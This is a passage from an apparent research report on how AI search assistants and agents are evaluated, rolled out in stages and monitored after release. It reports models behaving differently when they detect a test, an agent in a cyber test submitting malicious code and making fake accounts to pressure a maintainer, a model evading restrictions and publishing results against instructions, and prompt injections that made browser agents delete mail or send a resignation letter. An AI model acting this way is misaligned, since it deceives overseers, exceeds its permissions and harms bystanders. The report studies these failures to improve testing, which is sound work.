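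peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a large effect in a short, tentative experiment with Claude Fable 5.2. In a task designed to tempt the model into a forbidden shortcut, it took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same sentence changed the rate only from 57% to 53%. The sentence also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that the apparent purpose of a test matters more than the fact of being tested.

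Replaying real conversations should reduce errors in both directions, since most contain few clues that a test is under way or what it is for. But graders still have to detect misbehaviour, and for several categories they depend on the model's written reasoning. They count a fabricated fact, for instance, only if the reasoning shows that the fabrication was deliberate. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report from AISI (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many of the properties that make such oversight possible are weakening, some of them faster than AISI expected. For example, according to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing any steps. The hardest problems that earlier models had solved this way would take about six minutes. If a future model fabricates a fact without any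 sign of it in its reasoning, graders will miss it both in the simulation and after release, so the predicted and measured rates of fabrication would agree but both be too low.

### World events, new tools and rare failures

Williams and colleagues describe their forecasts as estimates for the conversations they sampled. World events, the seasons and new products all change what people ask. The conversations behind the GPT-5.4 forecasts ended in January 2026, so even a larger sample from the same period could not have included questions about the rumour that Donald Trump had died of rabies that June.

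New tools can change what users ask and how a model can fail. If a developer connects a chatbot to people's email for the first time, the chatbot's old logs contain no requests to sort an inbox and no marketing messages with hidden instructions. Williams and colleagues' results come from fairly similar models in the same product, and they say these results are not evidence that the method would work after a sudden change of this kind.

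The method, as OpenAI has used it, also cannot detect failures that occur in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. The researchers suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to cause trouble, then adjusting the estimate to account for the oversampling. This could reveal rare failures that past conversations can trigger. If a failure depends on a capability the old model lacked, there may be no such conversation to replay, and the researchers recommend other tests aimed at those risks.

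## Tests run on the live web

Testing on the live web removes several differences between a private test environment and actual use. The system gets a commercial search engine's ranking, pages published that morning, and spam that the compilers of a frozen collection may have filtered out. Its tools run into real problems, such as pages that load slowly or demand a login. Testers can also count how often a search returns a manipulated page rather than guess.

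The count applies only to the days of the test. A live test of Grok 4 on 7 July 2025 could not have revealed that the model would later give its surname as "Hitler", because Grok first called itself "MechaHitler" the next day.

### More questions or more days

In a hypothetical example, false stories capable of fooling a chatbot appear at random, once a month on average. The chance that none appears during a test lasting d days is

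e^(−d/30).

A five-day test would have an 85% chance of missing every such story. Asking ten times as many questions in those five days would not change that. Spreading the questions over two months would cut the chance to 14%, but few developers would want to delay a release that long. A tester who did catch a story would also learn mainly about that one, since Guerra and colleagues found large unexplained differences between invented claims.

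A live test is hard to repeat. If a developer tests one model in March and its successor in June, a change in the failure rate may come from the new model or from changes in the web. Running both models on the same questions at the same time avoids most of this problem. The developer can also save every page the models retrieve as a snapshot for later tests, though the snapshot will become outdated.

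### When an agent finds the test itself

In search-time contamination, a system comes across a test's questions or answers on the web while taking the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured this with six sets of medical and scientific questions. Most came from exams, whose questions are widely copied on preparation sites, flashcard collections and forums. The main agent tested was Tongyi DeepResearch, an openly available system that logs every search and every page it opens. While working through one question, it opened a page on Chegg, a homework site, that gave the answer. It then dropped its own reasoning and adopted that answer.

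The researchers distinguish three levels of leakage. The table shows how they detect each level and how often it occurred in two of the sets. One set has 2,089 questions from MedMCQA, which draws on Indian medical entrance exams. The other has 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard questions. One question can count at several levels.

| Level | What the agent encounters | How the researchers detect it | MedMCQA | HLE |
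|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | A search result whose address suggests a test dataset or exam site | Compare the address with a list of patterns | 74% | 48% |
| Question context | A page with the question's wording but not its answer | Measure the longest passage that the page shares with the question | 14% | 3% |
| Explicit answer | A page with both the question and the correct answer | Have another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, read the page | 24% | 2% |

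The detector for explicit answers seems fairly reliable. When the researchers checked it by hand on 160 questions from another set, it raised no false alarms and missed about a sixth of the leaks. The metadata figures are much less reliable. The list of address patterns includes the words "test" and "question", so an ordinary page about a blood test could match. On MedMCQA, the agent scored 86% on questions with a metadata match and 90% on those without one.

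On MedMCQA questions where the agent found the answer online, its tentative answer was right 19% of the time just before that and 79% just after, counting steps with no tentative answer as wrong. It eventually got about 95% of these questions right, and excluding them lowers its overall score from 87% to about 85%. It scored 72% without search, so copied answers seem to explain only a small part of the improvement from search.

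Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on the HLE questions. This matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 HLE questions, 24.8%, and its score on those with no sign of leakage, 20.8%. But the agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149, and excluding those three lowers its score by 1.5 points. Most of the remaining gap comes from questions with only a metadata match. The researchers assume that the groups of questions are equally difficult, but those with only a metadata match may have been easier.

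A high rate of leakage doesn't always mean an inflated score, either. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another of the sets. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks could have added little to its score. Valyu, a research agent that appears to search a restricted set of sources, had no leaks on the same questions, but it did have leaks when the questions came from articles in PubMed, a medical database it searches.

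Among other remedies, the paper recommends isolated sandboxes, where every agent searches the same closed collection. Sandboxes make sense for measuring how well a model reasons, but they remove the current pages and real search rankings that live-web tests are meant to include. A tester who needs those can log what the agent reads and discard the contaminated questions afterwards, but this requires the full log, which outsiders rarely get from commercial research products.

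Contamination can also make a system look safer than it is. Once reporters have exposed an invented product such as the Apollo-9 fitness tracker, a search for it may return their reports. A chatbot that then warns users about the Apollo-9 might still recommend a fake product that no one has exposed yet.

### Questions about recent facts

Another way to avoid contamination is to write questions about facts too new for the answers to have spread. *LiveBrowseComp* builds its questions from databases of news events, films, video games, software flaws, sports matches and earthquakes. Reviewers rejected any question that was answerable from pages more than 90 days old, and any that one of three people solved within half an hour.

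All 11 models scored below 2% on the questions without search and between 28% and 43% with it, so nearly all of a model's score with search reflects what it found. However, the questions are available on Hugging Face, one of the sites where Wang and colleagues look for leaks. Anyone who uses them later would have to check that the agents had not found them there, and newer models may have learned the facts in training. Dammu proposes generating new questions for each run from a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts) in a way that keeps the runs comparable.

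The rules that make *LiveBrowseComp* a good test of search also exclude breaking news. The benchmark leaves out widely reported events because developers may train models on them within days. That rule would have excluded the claim about Chinese cargo planes flying to Iran. The benchmark also leaves out questions whose answers might change during the 90 days, such as a film's total box-office takings. A high score is therefore weak evidence about how a system handles the first hours of a war, when many people are asking about it and the early reports may be false.

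### Developer access and the public product

Full Fact comes closer to testing breaking news, because its reporters ask chatbots about false claims they are about to debunk. But it ran the tests through developer interfaces, and OpenAI and Google dispute whether the results apply to their public products.

OpenAI also objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts rather than the images or videos themselves. Google said the trial used "out-of-date Gemini models". Full Fact replied that it could not tell which model people were getting in the apps or on the websites, so it had sampled three versions of Gemini. X did not respond to questions about Grok's errors.

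Google's point about old models answers only part of the criticism. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which belonged to Google's newest generation at the time, made nine of the 39 errors that Full Fact lists, either alone or with other models. OpenAI's point about links is stronger, since most of the errors concern pictures and videos, and a chatbot that could not open a post may have been guessing about an image it never saw. Answering confidently in that case is still a fault, but a different one from mistaking a fake picture for a real one.

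The general objection to developer access also deserves weight, because a difference in software may have caused OpenAI's worst forecast, the one for calculator hacking. If such a difference can mislead the company that built the product, it can easily mislead a charity, or an outside institute that tests an unreleased model through a developer interface. The companies could do much to resolve this problem by telling testers which model and settings the public product uses, or by giving them accounts on the product itself.

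### Altered results for automated visitors

Even a tester with the right model and settings may not get the search results that people get. In September 2026, rank trackers, programs that record where websites appear in Google's results, began to receive normal-looking pages that listed the wrong sites. Nozzle's *Poisoned Google SERPs*, first published on 10 October, describes the problem in detail ("SERP" means search engine results page), using pages from the datasets of Nozzle's customers. Nozzle sells rank-tracking data, so it has a commercial interest in attributing strange rankings to Google and in showing that it can spot them.

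Nozzle compared each page with earlier results for the same search. It counted a page as altered if fewer than half of the usual sites appeared and those sites later returned. By that measure, 8.0% of the pages it could judge since 13 September were altered, up from 0.17% before. Nozzle's 21 October update also counted changes on the second page of results, and the share rose to 22.6% on average and 43.5% on the worst day. Most of that increase comes from the broader definition, so the two averages don't show that the problem nearly tripled.

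A search for "white label local seo" normally returned companies that sell marketing services. Three days later it returned a steakhouse, a directory of county health departments and the US government's website. Nozzle's *Google Plays Dumb* describes a similar fault in a search for "easy strawberry jam". The AI Overview gave a jam recipe, but the results below it were about a television series called *Easy*. A tester who collected only the ordinary results would have been misled about the AI Overview's sources.

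Other companies report the same thing. DemandSphere found wrong results in 11% of its daily checks (Rijo, 2026, *Google returns wrong results on 11% of DemandSphere's daily rank checks*). AccuRanker found them in 40% of its first attempts to fetch desktop results on 24 October. These companies sell similar products and share Nozzle's interest, but they collect their data separately, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that something changed.

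The reason is less certain. Google had made no public statement by 19 October (Rijo, 2026, *Google feeds rank trackers swapped results on 8% of pages, Nozzle finds*). Nozzle states as fact that Google is responding to AI companies that collect its results in bulk. In an analysis for Search Engine Journal, *Google Is Poisoning Search Results For Rank Trackers*, Montti (2026) writes only that Google "may be" trying to deter those companies. In *Third-Party Google Rank Tracking Not Fully Working Now*, Schwartz (2026) also assumes that the targets are AI bots and not the trackers. In December, Montti (2026) connected the disruption to Google's reports on its efforts against distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's outputs (*Google's AI Distillation Reports Add New Context To SERP Poisoning*). This connection supports the explanation but does not confirm it.

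AI tests are exposed to the same problem. *LiveBrowseComp* and the main experiments on search-time contamination both obtained search results through Serper, the service that the Cornell team also used. The two studies date from May and June, before the reported change, and the reports about rank trackers don't establish whether Serper was affected. But an agent that runs many searches needs only one bad page to go wrong. If 8% of result pages were wrong, independently of one another, the chance of at least one in ten searches would be

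1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 57%.

The wrong pages probably cluster on certain days and connections, so they would affect fewer runs than this but badly distort some of those.

The errors could also bias a test of planted content. Nozzle found that Reddit, Facebook and Quora appeared more often on the altered pages, so a tester who counted how often searches return user-written pages would overestimate how often ordinary users are exposed to planted comments.

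Rank trackers can detect altered pages because they repeat the same searches every day and know which sites to expect. AI agents write new queries each time, so their testers have no history to compare against. A tester could repeat a sample of an agent's searches by hand in an ordinary browser, but would have to do so before the real results changed.

### Harm to people outside the test

In February 2026, a BBC journalist published a page on his own website that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the invented ranking. The experiment tested every step from publication to answer, including whether a search engine would pick up a new page. The claim was unlikely to hurt anyone because it was silly and concerned the journalist himself. But it was easy to spread because hardly any other pages covered the subject,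 and his report on the experiment makes the same question much less useful to later testers.

The Cornell team refused to publish its test content and used GEOSTORM instead. Publishing it would have been riskier than publishing the hot-dog page, because it included a recommendation for a nonexistent supplement and the target pages were forum threads that strangers read and volunteers moderate. Deleting a comment after the test would not remove copies that other sites or AI systems had already made. However, the team could not measure how quickly moderators would remove a comment without publishing one.

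Guerra and colleagues published pages with harmless false claims about subjects that few people look up. This limits the number of people misled, but also what the test can measure, because the false claims that matter most concern health, money or war, and a tester can't responsibly publish those.

An agent that can act online may harm strangers even if the tester publishes nothing. In July 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI's October account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, reports that no harm resulted. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, published the same month, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

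AISI later replayed the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real person unconnected to the test did not make it attack less often, although it often said attacking would be harmful when AISI asked it separately. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use. Since the model attacked in the replays too, a realistic copy of the project might well have revealed the behaviour without involving a stranger.

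Testers can reduce this risk by letting an agent read live pages while blocking it from posting, buying or uploading anything. Its answers still depend on the current web, but its purchases, emails and code changes have to go to simulated services, so testers no longer see how the real ones would respond.

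## Staged rollouts

To find out how an agent behaves with real accounts and real shops, a developer eventually has to let it use them. A staged rollout limits the harm this can do. The developer releases the agent to a small group of users first, then to larger groups if nothing goes wrong.

### Forms of gradual release

In shadow running, a developer sends each user's request to both the old system and the new one, but shows the user only the old system's answer. The new system reads that day's web pages, but nobody outside the company reads what it writes, so its output can't change what it or any other system reads later. This method suits a search assistant better than an agent. If a user asks for a pizza, only one of the two systems can order it. The new system has to stop before paying, so the developer never sees how it would have handled a declined card.

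Many developers start with a small group of users, such as employees, paying subscribers or volunteers from a waiting list. They give the system real tasks, and they can publish its answers or let it send emails. But they are rarely typical users and may be more careful than most.

A random share of traffic is more representative. Engineers call releasing a change to such a share a canary release. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for software engineers, defines it as a "partial and time-limited deployment" of a change, together with its evaluation. The rest of the service, which doesn't get the change, is the control.

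Developers can also limit what a system may do, whoever is using it. They may block certain websites or require the user's approval before a purchase.

| Form | Does live content reach the system? | Can its outputs change that content? |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Yes | No, if the developer blocks every action |
| Small user group | Yes, but only what this group's tasks bring in | Yes, usually on a small scale |
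| Random share of traffic | Yes, much as in full release | Yes, roughly in proportion to the share |
| Limits on actions | Yes, except from blocked sites | Only through the actions still allowed |

Canary releases, which try each change on a few users first, work well for ordinary software because it often breaks when someone changes it. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. However, an AI search tool can start repeating a false story when its developer has changed nothing, so there is no release to try on a few users first.

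### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose every conversation has the same small chance p of a failure, independently of the others. As with repeated attacks, the chance of at least one failure in n conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. The same is true of a stage of that size. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is

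1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%.

About nine times in ten, then, the developer sees nothing and goes ahead with the release.

| Failure rate | Chance of at least one in a stage of 1 million | Average number in 1 billion conversations after release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.995% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 63% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 9.5% | 100 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 10 |

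A stage with no failures still puts a limit on p. To find the highest rate that would produce no failures at least 5% of the time, set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05. For small p, this gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 1 million conversations without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 3 per million, thirty times the true rate in the example. A developer who planned for a billion conversations could rule out much more than 3,000 failures, but could not rule out 100.

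These figures assume that someone notices every failure. If graders and user reports catch only half, the chance of learning about the once-in-10-million failure drops to 4.9%. People are unlikely to report a planted recommendation that they believe.

Conversations from the same person are not independent either. If a failure occurs only with an unusual email program that one person in 10,000 uses, a pilot with 1,000 people has a 9.5% chance of including anyone who uses that program. Letting the same people chat for another month would add conversations but would not change that chance.

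### Why the bound doesn't carry forward

When the chance of failure differs between conversations, the calculation still limits the average over the stage. If p₁ is the chance of failure in the first conversation, p₂ in the second and so on, no failures in n conversations implies, with the same 95% confidence, that

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n ≤ about 3/n.

Every term refers to a past conversation, so to apply the bound to next month, the developer has to assume that next month's average will be no higher.

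The date alone can make that assumption false. A search assistant that completed a rollout stage without errors in May 2026 could not have repeated the June story about Donald Trump and rabies during that stage.

A product also becomes more valuable to attackers as it gains users. In a hypothetical example, a seller can plant pages that fool one in 100 users of a new shopping agent. The pages cost $2,000, and each fooled user brings in $20. During a pilot with 1,000 users, the pages would bring in only $200, so the seller wouldn't plant them. The attack becomes profitable above 10,000 users, and at a million users it brings in $200,000.

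If the 1,000 pilot users have 100 conversations each and no failures occur, the developer calculates an upper bound of 3 failures per 100,000 conversations. After full release, one user in 100 is fooled once in 100 conversations, which is 10 failures per 100,000. The bound was correct for the pilot, which was too small to attract the attack.

A staged rollout can also miss a feedback loop, because the loop's strength depends on the number of users. In the earlier example, chatbot A had an R of 1.2, meaning that each repetition of a false claim caused 1.2 more on average, and each published answer exposed 200 later ones. If the developer gives the new chatbot only 1% of traffic, a published answer exposes about two of the new chatbot's later answers, and R falls to 0.012. The claim dies out during the 1% stage but spreads after full release. This assumes that the old chatbot, which still handles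 the other 99%, doesn't repeat the claim itself.

A small pilot could reveal a loop within one person's saved memory if the pilot lasts long enough, because this failure doesn't depend on the number of users. For example, an assistant that stores a planted instruction can act on it a week later.

### Comparing both systems at the same time

Suppose a developer gives a new chatbot to 5% of users in the week a war starts. These rates of repeating false claims are invented:

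| | Old chatbot | New chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Week before the stage | 0.5% | Not in use |
| Week of the stage | 1.4% | 1.5% |

The new chatbot looks three times as bad when compared with the previous week, but it is about as good as the old chatbot in the same week, so the war accounts for nearly all of the increase. The same mistake can make a worse chatbot look like an improvement if its week is quiet.

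Williams and colleagues found that typical rates of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next. This makes it even more important to compare the old and new models at the same time. The developer should also assign users at random. If volunteers get the new chatbot and everyone else keeps the old one, any difference in misbehaviour could be due to the volunteers' unusual questions.

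Detecting a change in the rate of a rare failure requires large comparison groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a failure rate has doubled from 1 to 2 per 100,000 conversations, at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 2.4 million conversations in each group.

Even a large, randomized comparison of the old and new systems can miss or obscure a problem in two ways. If the same planted page misleads both systems, their failure rates are equal and the comparison shows nothing wrong. If people publish the new system's false answers, the old system may retrieve them, which raises both rates and hides where the problem began. A new product such as a browser agent may have no predecessor to compare it with, although its developer can still test two sets of safeguards side by side.

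### Google's AI Overviews

Google introduced AI Overviews to everyone in the United States in May 2024, after testing generated summaries for a year in an experiment called SGE. 9to5Google (2024) observed that the summaries appeared on almost every search early in the experiment and less often as the launch approached, so the product changed while Google was testing it.

Google's blog post *AI Overviews* lists the tests the company ran before the launch: attacks by its own testers, samples of typical queries, and a trial on a share of search traffic. Google found that the summaries were about as accurate as featured snippets, the short extracts it already showed above some results.

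Within days of the launch, people were sharing a summary that recommended glue to keep cheese on pizza and another that answered "How many rocks should I eat?" Google traced the rocks answer to a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. Hardly anything else online addressed the question, which made it a data void. Google also says many of the most alarming screenshots were fake, including ones about depression and about smoking during pregnancy.

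The old Reddit joke that probably led to the glue answer had been online throughout the experiment. The launch changed how many people asked questions and what kinds they asked. Google says practically nobody had asked about eating rocks before the screenshots spread, and that some people then made up nonsensical searches to provoke errors. Running the experiment on a larger share of ordinary traffic would have done little to catch a bad answer to a question that almost nobody asked. Testers who made up odd questions and looked for jokes among the sources would have had a better chance of finding such errors.

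Google made more than a dozen changes. It reduced the use of satire and of user-written content that could mislead, and it stopped showing summaries for some kinds of query. It also said it aimed not to show summaries for hard news, which should reduce exposure to false claims in the first hours of an event.

Google reported policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with a summary. This figure counts only summaries that broke Google's content rules, for example by being harmful or obscene, so it excludes harmless wrong answers. It also counts each query once, however many people saw the answer. But if violations were that rare, a trial covering a million different queries would have had at most a 13% chance of including one.

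### Anthropic's Chrome extension

Anthropic began a pilot of Claude for Chrome in August 2025 with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. The extension lets Claude click, type and fill in forms in the user's browser. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* says that internal tests can't reproduce the sites people visit, the requests they make or the way malicious content appears in practice.

Before the pilot, Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. In one that succeeded without the safeguards, an email presented as coming from the security team got Claude to delete the user's messages without asking. On a separate set of four attack types specific to browsers, such as invisible form fields, the safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero.

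In the pilot, Anthropic also blocked financial, adult and piracy sites, and Claude asked before publishing, buying or sharing personal data. Anthropic ran its attack tests in an experimental mode with fewer of these confirmations, so the 11.2% doesn't reflect all the protection pilot users had. Anthropic asked for volunteers without sensitive setups and advised them to start with trusted sites. That was sensible, but it probably meant the volunteers encountered fewer attacks than later users would.

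In November 2025, Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers and published a test that gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. The extension, still in beta, became available on all paid plans on 18 December, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*. It became generally available on 26 August 2026. By then, no attack in the original test succeeded against the newest models, so Anthropic replaced the test with stronger attacks from professional testers, according to its *Claude in Chrome is generally available*.

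| Test | Safeguards added | Attack success without them | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, 123 cases | August 2025 | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025, adaptive attacker, Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| November 2025, adaptive attacker, Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| August 2026, professional attacks, Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| August 2026, professional attacks, Opus 5 | August 2026 | 3.8% | 0% |

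Attack success rates from different tests are not comparable, because Anthropic changed the attacks, the grading and some of the models' settings. The effect of the safeguards within each test is more informative. The August 2025 safeguards halved attack success on the cases Anthropic had at the time. Against the adaptive attacker three months later, they cut it by only 5% for Opus 4.5 and by at most 22% for the other models. The November safeguards cut it by more than four-fifths in November, but by about 5% on the following year's attacks. The zero attack success rate for Opus 5 is a good result, but it also comes from attacks known when Anthropic published it.

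None of these rates measures how often attacks succeeded against actual users. Anthropic says it trains Claude on a growing library of attacks, some of which come from real-world monitoring, but it doesn't say what share came from the pilot. The pilot may have been a valuable source of new attacks, but Anthropic's figures don't show whether it was.

The limits also loosened in August 2026, when Claude became able to approve its own actions in the browser. A separate classifier checks each action against the user's request. A year of use in which people approved many of the actions is weak evidence about an agent that approves its own, because attentive users may have stopped some failures before they did harm.

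### OpenAI's browser agents

OpenAI released Operator, an agent with its own browser, to a limited group in January 2025. In its *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI gave the limits of outside testing as a reason for starting small. It had asked outside testers to avoid tasks that could do real harm, so some of them built mock websites and emails to demonstrate attacks. OpenAI acknowledged that their findings might not capture the worst real-world risks.

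Some problems were common enough to find before any release. In 100 tasks like those users might request, the model without safeguards made 13 troublesome mistakes. Five were hard to reverse or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that asking users to confirm important actions cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. It also had Operator refuse banking transactions and pause on email sites when the user looked away.

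OpenAI collected 31 scenarios in which an earlier version of the model had followed injected instructions. The model followed them in 62% of the scenarios with no safeguards, 47% with warnings in its prompt and 23% after further training. OpenAI judged only one of the remaining cases a serious concern, and a separate monitor detected it. In May, according to OpenAI, a new model followed the instructions in 20% of the same scenarios, about one fewer.

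The preview was open to anyone who paid for the most expensive ChatGPT subscription. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator* describes how a security researcher bought a month's access for $200 and got the agent to leak personal data. A small rollout can therefore include skilled attackers, which makes it a better test than its size suggests, provided they report what they find.

In October 2025, OpenAI launched Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent. Within days, users demonstrated successful prompt injections, one of which used buttons with hidden "copy to clipboard" actions (Fortune, 2025). Two months later, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) disclosed a new class of attacks that the company's human testers and outside reports had both missed. OpenAI had trained a model to write attacks, try them against a simulated copy of the agent and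 revise them. In one example, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's boss instead. OpenAI retrained the agent and updated it for all users.

That attack did not require a live product. OpenAI could in principle have found it before October with the same automated attacker, so better testing might have revealed some of what the company learned after the launch.

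OpenAI withdrew Atlas in July 2026, after ten months (Hale, *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*, 2026). Some of the agent's features moved to ChatGPT's desktop app and a Chrome extension (MediaPost, *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes*, 2026). The record from Atlas applies only partly to those products, since they may handle pages and permissions differently.

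### Two releases in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model that could work on one problem for a very long time. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports failures that the company's existing tests had missed. Earlier models usually stopped when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying to get around it. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions, not just single actions. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only cases the company judged minor. Several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI had seen no serious repeat.

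This is the strongest of these cases for staged release, because OpenAI found the failures while few people had access and stopped before expanding access. But the model also affected the outside world during this stage. In an internal evaluation, it posted a method for training small language models on a public GitHub page, despite instructions to share results only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants in the public contest had already seen it, and six successive record entries cited it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which had read the post during another company's evaluation. Pausing the model could not undo this, and the answer is now on the web for any later test that uses the same contest.

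OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through much shorter stages. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release on 3 September, describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, in which Astra got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. That sample would have about a 5% chance of including a failure that occurs once in a million tasks. The model went first to selected organisations, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that paying ChatGPT users and developers were to get it "in the coming days". Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the first stage was mainly meant to give businesses time to fix security flaws the model could find. A few days may help with that, but leave little time for a false news story to appear or for attackers to learn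 how the model responds.

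## Continuous monitoring after release

After a rollout ends, only people who keep checking the released system will notice when it starts repeating a new false story. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "monitoring" to mean any measurement made once a system is at least partly in use. The term covers both an automatic check of every answer and a quarterly audit.

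### What a monitor can watch

Some signals reveal exposure to harmful content, and others reveal the failure that may follow.

| Signal | Who can see it | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to a fixed list of questions, asked repeatedly | Anyone who can use the product | Failure, on those questions |
| Pages and snippets that the searches return | The company that runs the system | Exposure |
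| Sites that the answers cite | Anyone, for the answers they can see | Part of the exposure |
| Tool calls | The company, and sometimes the user | Failure, when the call itself does harm |
| User reports | The company | Failures that users recognise |
| Outside audits | The auditor, and readers of the results | Failure, on the auditor's questions |

A fixed list of questions makes results easy to compare from day to day, but it omits false stories that appear after the list is written. Monitoring also requires asking each question several times, because answers vary. If a system repeats a false claim in 40% of its answers, asking once has a 60% chance of missing it. Asking five times reduces that chance to about 8%.

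A sudden change in cited sites can be an early warning, but these sites vary so much from day to day that an alert for every new one would go off constantly. A week-old site cited in answers to many unrelated questions is more suspicious. In the test by NPR and NewsGuard, state-aligned sites appeared more often in the answers where Claude failed to debunk a false story than in those where it succeeded, so citations would have given some warning there. But citations are an incomplete record. NPR also reports a finding from Washington University in St. Louis that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews.

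Tool calls are more direct evidence because the log records the harmful action itself, such as an agent sending a file to an address its user never mentioned. A change in a tool's description reveals exposure before the agent acts.

Counting both exposures and failures helps a company find the cause of a problem. In the lawn example, exposure rose while the conditional failure rate stayed the same, so the company should look for new pages that carry the comment. If failures had doubled while exposure stayed the same, it should instead suspect a rewritten comment or a change in the model or its prompt. A company that counted only failures could not distinguish these cases.

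### Why a plausible wrong answer raises no alarm

Ordinary software often fails by crashing, timing out or returning an error code, and engineers set alarms for these events. An AI system can give a false answer without any of them happening. When DuckDuckGo's Search Assist repeated the false story that Donald Trump had died of rabies, each part of the software could have worked as its engineers intended.

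Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories, including operational monitoring, which measures whether a service runs consistently, and functionality monitoring, which measures whether the system still works as intended. The rabies answer would pass an operational check. A functionality check would catch it only by comparing it with reliable information that Trump is alive, and such information is easy to find about a president but hard to find about a towing company in a small town.

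A company can have a second model check the answers, but if that model searches the same web while few reliable pages exist, it may find the same false page and approve the answer. Users face the same problem. Microsoft told NPR that it encourages them to review sources for accuracy, but a user who followed Search Assist's link to the rabies article would have found that the article supported the answer.

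A useful check needs information from outside the false page, such as a list of claims that fact-checkers have already rejected. Without that, asking the chatbot to look at its sources again may help. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots usually give a better answer when he does this. A company could automatically recheck a sample of answers this way and have a person review any that change. Caulfield was describing his own experience, so someone would have to measure how many false answers this catches.

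### How long a failure lasts

Three periods separate the first wrong answer from the last:

delay = time until the next check + time to recognise the failure + time to repair it.

If checks take place every T days and a false claim appears at a random moment between them, the next check comes an average of T/2 days later. That is half a day for daily checks and about 45 days for quarterly audits.

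In a hypothetical example, a false claim spreads quickly and the number of wrong answers peaks on the second day. Suppose that t days after the claim appears, the daily number is proportional to t × e^(−t/2). The share of all the wrong answers that users have received by then is

1 − (1 + t/2) × e^(−t/2).

This is 26% after two days, 80% after six and 96% after ten. Suppose also that the system would give 10,000 wrong answers if nobody intervened, and that repair takes half a day. The last column is an average over all the times between checks when the claim could appear.

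| Checks | Time to recognise the failure | Average total delay | Wrong answers before the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | 1 day | 1.5 days | 1,770 |
| Daily | 1 day | 2 days | 2,640 |
| Daily | 4 hours | 1.2 days | 1,190 |
| Weekly | 1 day | 5 days | 6,540 |
| Quarterly | 1 day | 47 days | 9,710 |

Daily checks prevent about three-quarters of the wrong answers, compared with about 3% for a quarterly audit. Checking hourly instead of daily has limited benefit because a person still needs a day to establish that the claim is false. A company that checks daily would benefit more from reducing that verification time to four hours than from checking hourly.

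The quarterly audit could also miss the failure altogether, because by the time it runs, fact-checkers have usually published corrections and the system may answer correctly. Publishing the results adds more delay. NewsGuard ran its second-quarter audit in May 2026 and published it on 8 June, at least eight days after the last test.

Quarterly audits work much better for slow failures. If a planted recommendation stays in a forum for a year and produces wrong answers at a steady rate, a 47-day delay still leaves time to prevent 87% of those answers.

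These figures hold only if the check includes a question about the claim. A list of questions that nobody updates won't include one, however often the monitor runs the list. Full Fact avoids this by asking about current false claims, which requires people who follow the news. Rao and colleagues list the best interval between checks as an open question. The example suggests that it depends on how fast the failure spreads and how long people take to recognise it.

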